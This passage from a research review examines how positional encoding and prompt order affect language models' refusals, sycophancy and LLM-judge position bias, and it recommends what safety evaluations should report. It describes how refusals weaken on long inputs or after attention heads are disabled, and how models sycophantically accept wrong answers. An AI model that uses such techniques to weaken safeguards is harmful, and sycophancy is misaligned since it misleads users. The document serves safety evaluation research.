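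The models could nearly always find the relevant passages, so retrieval failure does not explain the unsafe responses either. When the implied aim was harmless, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash inferred it correctly in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. Retrieval is also where the effects of encoding are best documented. Settings unrelated to encoding made a much larger difference. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to implied aims 12% of the time with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort. A system prompt telling the model to consider possible harm raised GPT-4.1's average rate of safe responses from 20% to 76%.

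### Where a model stores refusal

Positional encoding would have little influence on refusals if they depended mostly on parts of the model that the encoding does not act on. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. The researchers took two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. The researchers copied part of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model and checked whether it began to refuse.

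The larger test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying the feed-forward (MLP) weights produced 61 refusals, while copying the attention weights produced 8. Copying the MLP weights also caused refusals on 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. Smaller tests on both pairs showed the same contrast for harmful prompts.

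In these models, RoPE acts only on attention. If safety training stores refusal behavior mainly in the MLP layers, changing the positional encoding should preserve most of it.

But the comparison is uneven, because the MLP layers are much larger than the attention layers. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the MLP weights of just four layers contain about as many parameters as the attention weights of all 28. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, they got between 4 and 13 refusals, depending on the layers, which is close to the 8 from copying all the attention weights. Part of the difference between 61 refusals with all the MLP weights and 8 with all the attention weights may therefore come from how much of the model changed. Copying all the MLP weights also failed to produce refusals on the other 39 prompts, which suggests that refusal often needs both kinds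 of weights.

A more basic objection is that attention determines what information reaches the MLP layers. At the end of a 50,000-token prompt, an MLP layer can respond to a harmful passage near the start only if attention has carried information forward from it. The transplant experiment did not test long inputs, so it could not reveal such a failure. Zong and colleagues note that their method shows where a model stores refusal, not how the model computes it.

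Other interventions confirm that attention matters for refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Llama 3 began to answer harmful requests after the researchers disabled 50 attention heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. Weakening 3% of those heads reduced the rate of harmful outputs below 10%.

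In Chen and colleagues' filters, a few heads accounted for much of the attention to unsafe passages, and largely the same heads did so in the base models. Fine-tuning had strengthened existing retrieval heads instead of creating new ones. These heads form during pretraining, under a particular encoding, so the encoding could affect what a filter later detects. The heads' measured effect was modest, however. Multiplying their attention to the unsafe passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect.

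### Prompt order and sycophancy

The order of a prompt also affects sycophancy. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) gave five models a question and a wrong answer attributed to an authority. All five accepted the wrong answer more often when it came after the question than before it, by up to 9.9 points.

Moving an instruction within the prompt can raise or lower refusals, depending on the model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied models that should decline to answer when an image lacks the necessary information. Moving an instruction about such cases from before the question to after it lowered refusals by 7.6 and 8.1 points in two InternVL models but raised them by 14.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These experiments moved text instead of changing only position IDs, so they don't isolate the effect of positional encoding.

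Training explains at least one form of sycophancy better than the encoding does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model to the final release. Base models rarely gave up a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Developers seldom change the type of encoding between these stages, so the encoding is unlikely to be the cause.

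### No direct test of the encoding

A literature search found no study that trained models differing only in their positional encoding and then measured refusal, sycophancy or honesty. It also found no such study of persona stability (whether a model keeps a consistent character), though it did not cover that topic separately.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained matched models, as did Schröder and colleagues. Their experiments are close to what is needed, but neither team tested refusals or sycophancy. For language models, the closest substitute is still the experiments in which changing position IDs weakened obedience to the system prompt, although they varied the positions within one encoding.

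*SafeRoPE* (2026) reports a similar result for FLUX, an image generator. Randomly changing the position IDs of the prompt's text made FLUX produce much less unsafe content when the prompt explicitly asked for it, and simple images kept their quality. But an image generator does not decide whether to refuse, so this is weak evidence about refusals in a language model.

A matched comparison would also need several training runs per encoding, because with only one model each, a difference in refusals could easily be due to chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models trained with the same recipe refused different harmful prompts. It also looked for a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, in 12 models from three pretraining runs. No single combination of layer and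 token position gave a direction that passed the paper's tests in all 12.

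## Position effects in evaluation results

Position can distort evaluation results in two ways. Many developers use one language model to judge the answers of others, and these judges often favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The software that runs a model can also change how the model encodes position, so the same weights can produce different scores. Changes to the encoding settings can lower scores sharply, but it is much less clear how much the encoding contributes to the judges' bias.

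### Judges that prefer a slot

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that models judging two answers often changed their verdict when the order was swapped. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, and three models judged which answer was better, in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favored the first answer. The test was hard because the two answers were very similar. Some of the bias came from the assistants' names. When the researchers renamed the two assistants, the share of questions on which Claude-v1 favored the first answer fell from 75% to 11%, so it had mainly preferred the name "Assistant A".

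Position bias varies widely among newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on the same benchmark and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. The two most biased judges also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeatable verdicts are not evidence that a judge is unbiased.

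Average position bias can be small even when many verdicts reverse, because preferences for the first and second slots cancel out. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

The direction of the bias varies too. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in 4.2%. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot once. Its bias was only 4.1 points in the test by Norman and colleagues. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* also favored the first slot more than twice as strongly in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French.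 A judge has the same positional encoding for every task and language, so the encoding alone cannot explain these differences.

### Heads and hidden states behind the bias

A few attention heads account for much of the position bias in LLM judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, disabled heads in 41 open judges. Disabling the top-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

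This result locates part of the bias in particular heads but does not show that the positional encoding causes it. A head that favors the first answer could be using RoPE, position information from the causal mask, or the labels in the prompt. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not vary these separately, and roughly half of the bias remained after they disabled the heads.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for judges' biases in their hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They added irrelevant cues to answers, such as the prefix "GPT-4:" or a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, and computed the direction in which each cue moved the hidden state. When an answer had no cue, adding this direction to the hidden state reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it moved biased scores back toward normal. Random directions of the same size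 had about a tenth of the effect.

The study did not include answer position among its seven types of bias, and its judges scored one answer at a time. It shows that researchers can find and control some judging biases inside a model, but it provides no evidence about position bias. Researchers could use the same method to look for a direction that represents "first answer".

### Removing order from the computation

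The order of two answers can affect a transformer's computation only through the causal mask and the positional encoding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, used this fact to build PINE, a method that makes a trained model give the same output in either order. It changes every layer in two ways:

- Each answer can attend to the other one, while the tokens within an answer still attend only backward.
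- The model assigns new position IDs to the answers. Each token first computes how much attention it would pay to each answer without positional encoding, and the answer with more attention gets the closer position. An answer's own tokens always treat it as the closest.

Neither step uses the original order, so the order cannot affect the verdict. The table shows how often several judges picked the better answer on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. The third column is the average of the first two.

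| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | 53.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.4% |

The Qwen1.5 models all use RoPE, but the two small ones favored the second slot and the largest favored the first. The type of encoding therefore does not determine the direction of the bias. PINE eliminated the bias but hardly improved Llama's average accuracy. It helped more on reasoning questions, where Llama 3 70B scored 87.6% with PINE and averaged 84.1% across the two fixed orders.

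The attention mask seems to matter more than the position IDs. When Llama 3 70B answered questions from several documents, letting the documents attend to each other produced most of the benefit. Reassigning their positions added 0.3 points on average, and 1.5 points with 20 documents. Yu and colleagues similarly found that the coordinates tracking position in Mistral 7B depended on the mask and hardly at all on position IDs.

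So positional encoding is one of two ways a judge gets information about order, and probably the less important one. How the judge uses that information depends on its training and the task. None of these studies compared judges that differ only in their encoding.

### What swapping the answers can fix

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and average the results. An invented example shows what this achieves. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 55% of pairs. The judge picks the better answer in 70% of cases and the first slot, whatever it contains, in the other 30%. Model A's win rate is then

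$$0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 = 68.5\% \text{ when A is first}, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.55 = 38.5\% \text{ when A is second}.$$

Averaged over both orders, A wins 53.5% of the verdicts. Swapping the order removes the advantage of the first slot, which would otherwise have made A look far better or far worse than it is. But the measured lead is only 7 points (53.5% to 46.5%), while A's true lead is 10 (55% to 45%), because the 30% of verdicts that ignore quality split evenly between the models.

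Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, which counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders and otherwise records a tie. If the judge chooses by position alone on the same 30% of pairs in both orders, A wins 38.5% of all pairs, loses 31.5% and ties the rest. A therefore wins 55% of the decided pairs, which is its true rate. The two rates match only if the judge is equally likely to choose by position in every pair. Real judges probably do so more often when the answers are close, which would make the decided pairs unrepresentative.

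Averaging results over both answer orders can lower accuracy. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer, averaging reduced the accuracy of 50 judges from 48.3% to 45.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram say this happened because position bias had partly hidden a bias toward length. Averaging raised accuracy on the seven other benchmarks they used.

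The order of the score descriptions can also bias a judge that scores one answer against a written scale. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) balanced the order of the five descriptions. This improved agreement with human raters in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges, and made no clear difference in the other 4.

Comparisons of three or more answers need more care. Showing them as ABC, BCA and CAB puts each answer in each slot once, but A still comes before B in two of the three orders. Balancing which answer comes first in each pair takes a larger set of orders, such as all six. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a check built on the same incomplete set of orders misses the same effects, and that averaging evens out a judge's preferences without correcting them.

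### YaRN on short inputs

An evaluator can change a model's score by changing how the software computes positions, even if the weights stay the same. The clearest example is YaRN, which slows RoPE's rotations so that a model can read longer inputs. The software often applies the same scaling factor to every input, and Li points out that this compresses positions in short inputs too.

Scaling RoPE for longer inputs can sharply lower a model's score at lengths it already handles. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested Llama 2 7B on RULER at 4,096 tokens, a length it handles without scaling. It scored 85.3 with ordinary RoPE and 29.1 with YaRN set to extend the input 16-fold. After further training on long texts, the YaRN versions scored 83 to 85 at that length, while versions that used ordinary RoPE with a larger base scored 88 to 90.

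A milder scaling factor of 4 also hurt performance in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), raising the perplexity of Mistral 7B on 512-token inputs from 7.6 to 19.4, although the paper describes the experiment as preliminary. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that YaRN lowered short-input scores in two other models, but *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* found no major loss at 4,000 tokens in small models. The effect evidently depends on the model, the scaling factor and any further training, so a score obtained without YaRN may not hold for the same model running with it. These studies measured perplexity and ability, not refusals.

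### Rounding errors and wrong position IDs

With exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every position ID has no effect on a RoPE model. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$ and every ID rises by $\Delta$, then

$$(R_{i+\Delta}\,q_i)^{\top}(R_{j+\Delta}\,k_j) = q_i^{\top} R_{(j+\Delta)-(i+\Delta)}\,k_j = q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\,k_j .$$

Shifting every token's position by the same amount leaves every attention score the same because the shift cancels. The same tokens should therefore produce the same output whether they are numbered 0 to 99 or 1,000 to 1,099.

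Most models compute these products in bf16 arithmetic, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, for example, it can store only multiples of 1/8. The software rotates each query and key, rounds the results and multiplies them. A shift changes the rotated coordinates and therefore the rounding errors, so its effect on the product no longer cancels exactly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that shifting all the position IDs in Llama 2 7B changed the attention weights in bf16, but the change disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the change was in attention to the first token, and the error in that token's scores grew with input length.

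To test whether bf16 rounding errors affect model ability, researchers packed several documents into each training input and prevented the documents from attending to each other. Restarting the position IDs at each document should then give the same result as numbering straight through. But restarting raised the RULER score in 14 of 17 comparisons, by up to 2.5 points, and lowered it by at most 0.5 points in the other three. These are small differences between single training runs, and they come from rounding during training, so they don't show that bf16 changes the behavior of a finished model.

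*Leyline* (2026) tests this more directly in deployment. To save time, software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. If an agent program deletes part of a conversation, the later tokens shift to earlier positions, and the software can rotate their cached keys to match instead of recomputing them. In bf16, this rotation left an error of about 1% to 3% in each stored number, regardless of how far the tokens moved. The first output token matched that of a full recomputation in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, the model's top two choices had been almost tied. Rounding error is therefore most likely to affect an evaluation when a model is close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

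Wrong position IDs could do more damage than rounding. Li lists padding, packed inputs, cached prompts and sliding windows as places where software can give a token inconsistent position IDs, but reports no measurements. One risk comes from scaling that adapts to input length. Suppose a model trained on 4,096 tokens has stored the key at position 4,000 with ordinary rotations. When the conversation reaches 8,192 tokens, the software halves the rotation speed of the slowest pair. The query at position 8,192 has then turned 4,096 ordinary steps in that pair, only 96 more than the stored key. At the new speed, 96 ordinary steps correspond to 192 positions, so the key seems to be 192 positions back instead of 4,192. To avoid this, the software has to store unrotated keys or keep the scaling factor fixed.

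Such errors could plausibly affect safety behavior, since Llama 3 followed its system prompt less closely when researchers changed only the position IDs.

### A test that separates length from position

When a model refuses less often on long inputs, the cause may be the additional text or the greater distance between positions. Comparing four versions of the same prompt can help separate these causes. Suppose each version opens with a passage that reveals a harmful aim and ends with a request that looks innocent without that passage. The refusal rates in the table are invented.

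| Version | Between the passage and the request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | Nothing | 95% |
| Filler text | 30,000 tokens of harmless text | 70% |
| Position-ID gap | No text, but 30,000 unused position IDs | 91% |
| Repeated content | 30,000 tokens of copies of the passage | |

The filler text lowers refusals by 25 points, and the gap lowers them by 4. In a RoPE model, the gap changes only the distance, so distance alone accounts for 4 of the 25 points. The other 21 appear only when there is text in between.

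The encoding may cause more than 4 points of the loss, because distance may do more harm when other text competes for attention. Suppose distance lowers the passage's attention score from 10 above that of every other token to 9 above. Its share of attention then falls from 99.5% to 98.8% if there are 100 other tokens, but from 42% to 21% if there are 30,000. Moving the filler in front of the passage would help detect this, since it restores the short distance but keeps the competing text. However, it also moves the passage away from the start, which can have its own effect.

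As in the LongGuard tests of safety filters, the repeated copies show whether dilution matters. If refusals return to about 95%, the harmless text was probably diluting the passage. If they stay near 70%, length itself is more likely to have caused the drop. As in LongGuard, the copies cannot reveal weak attention to distant text, so the gap tests for it by leaving the only copy far away.

Shifting all position IDs by the same amount is a useful check on the software. Under RoPE, the refusal rate should stay at 95%, apart from small rounding effects. A larger change would suggest an error in how the software assigns positions.

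With only 200 independent prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference would run from about −1 to 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Using the same prompts in every version and comparing results prompt by prompt would make the estimate more precise. The test also requires control over position IDs, so outside researchers usually need an open model.

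### What a safety evaluation should report

These effects are easy to miss when a report gives only a model's name and one average score. A safety evaluation should include:

- The encoding settings. For a RoPE model, Li recommends recording the base, the share of rotated coordinates, the original training length, the type and factor of any scaling, and how the software assigns position IDs in packed inputs, caches and sliding windows. The numerical precision belongs here too.
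- The input lengths in tokens, with a separate score for each. If the operator has extended the model's input length, the report should also compare short-input scores before and after the change.
- The placement of the decisive text. A grid of scores by length and placement shows whether a model fails on all long inputs or only when the harmful passage is in the middle.
- The order of the answers given to a judge. The report should state how many verdicts changed after swapping and which slot they favored, as well as the average.
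- The score for each task. Enouen and Galhotra's hybrid model had a higher RULER average than the all-RoPE model but was worse at choosing between similar keys, and a single average would have hidden that weakness. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests need separate scores for the same reason, because a model that stops understanding long inputs may refuse more of both.
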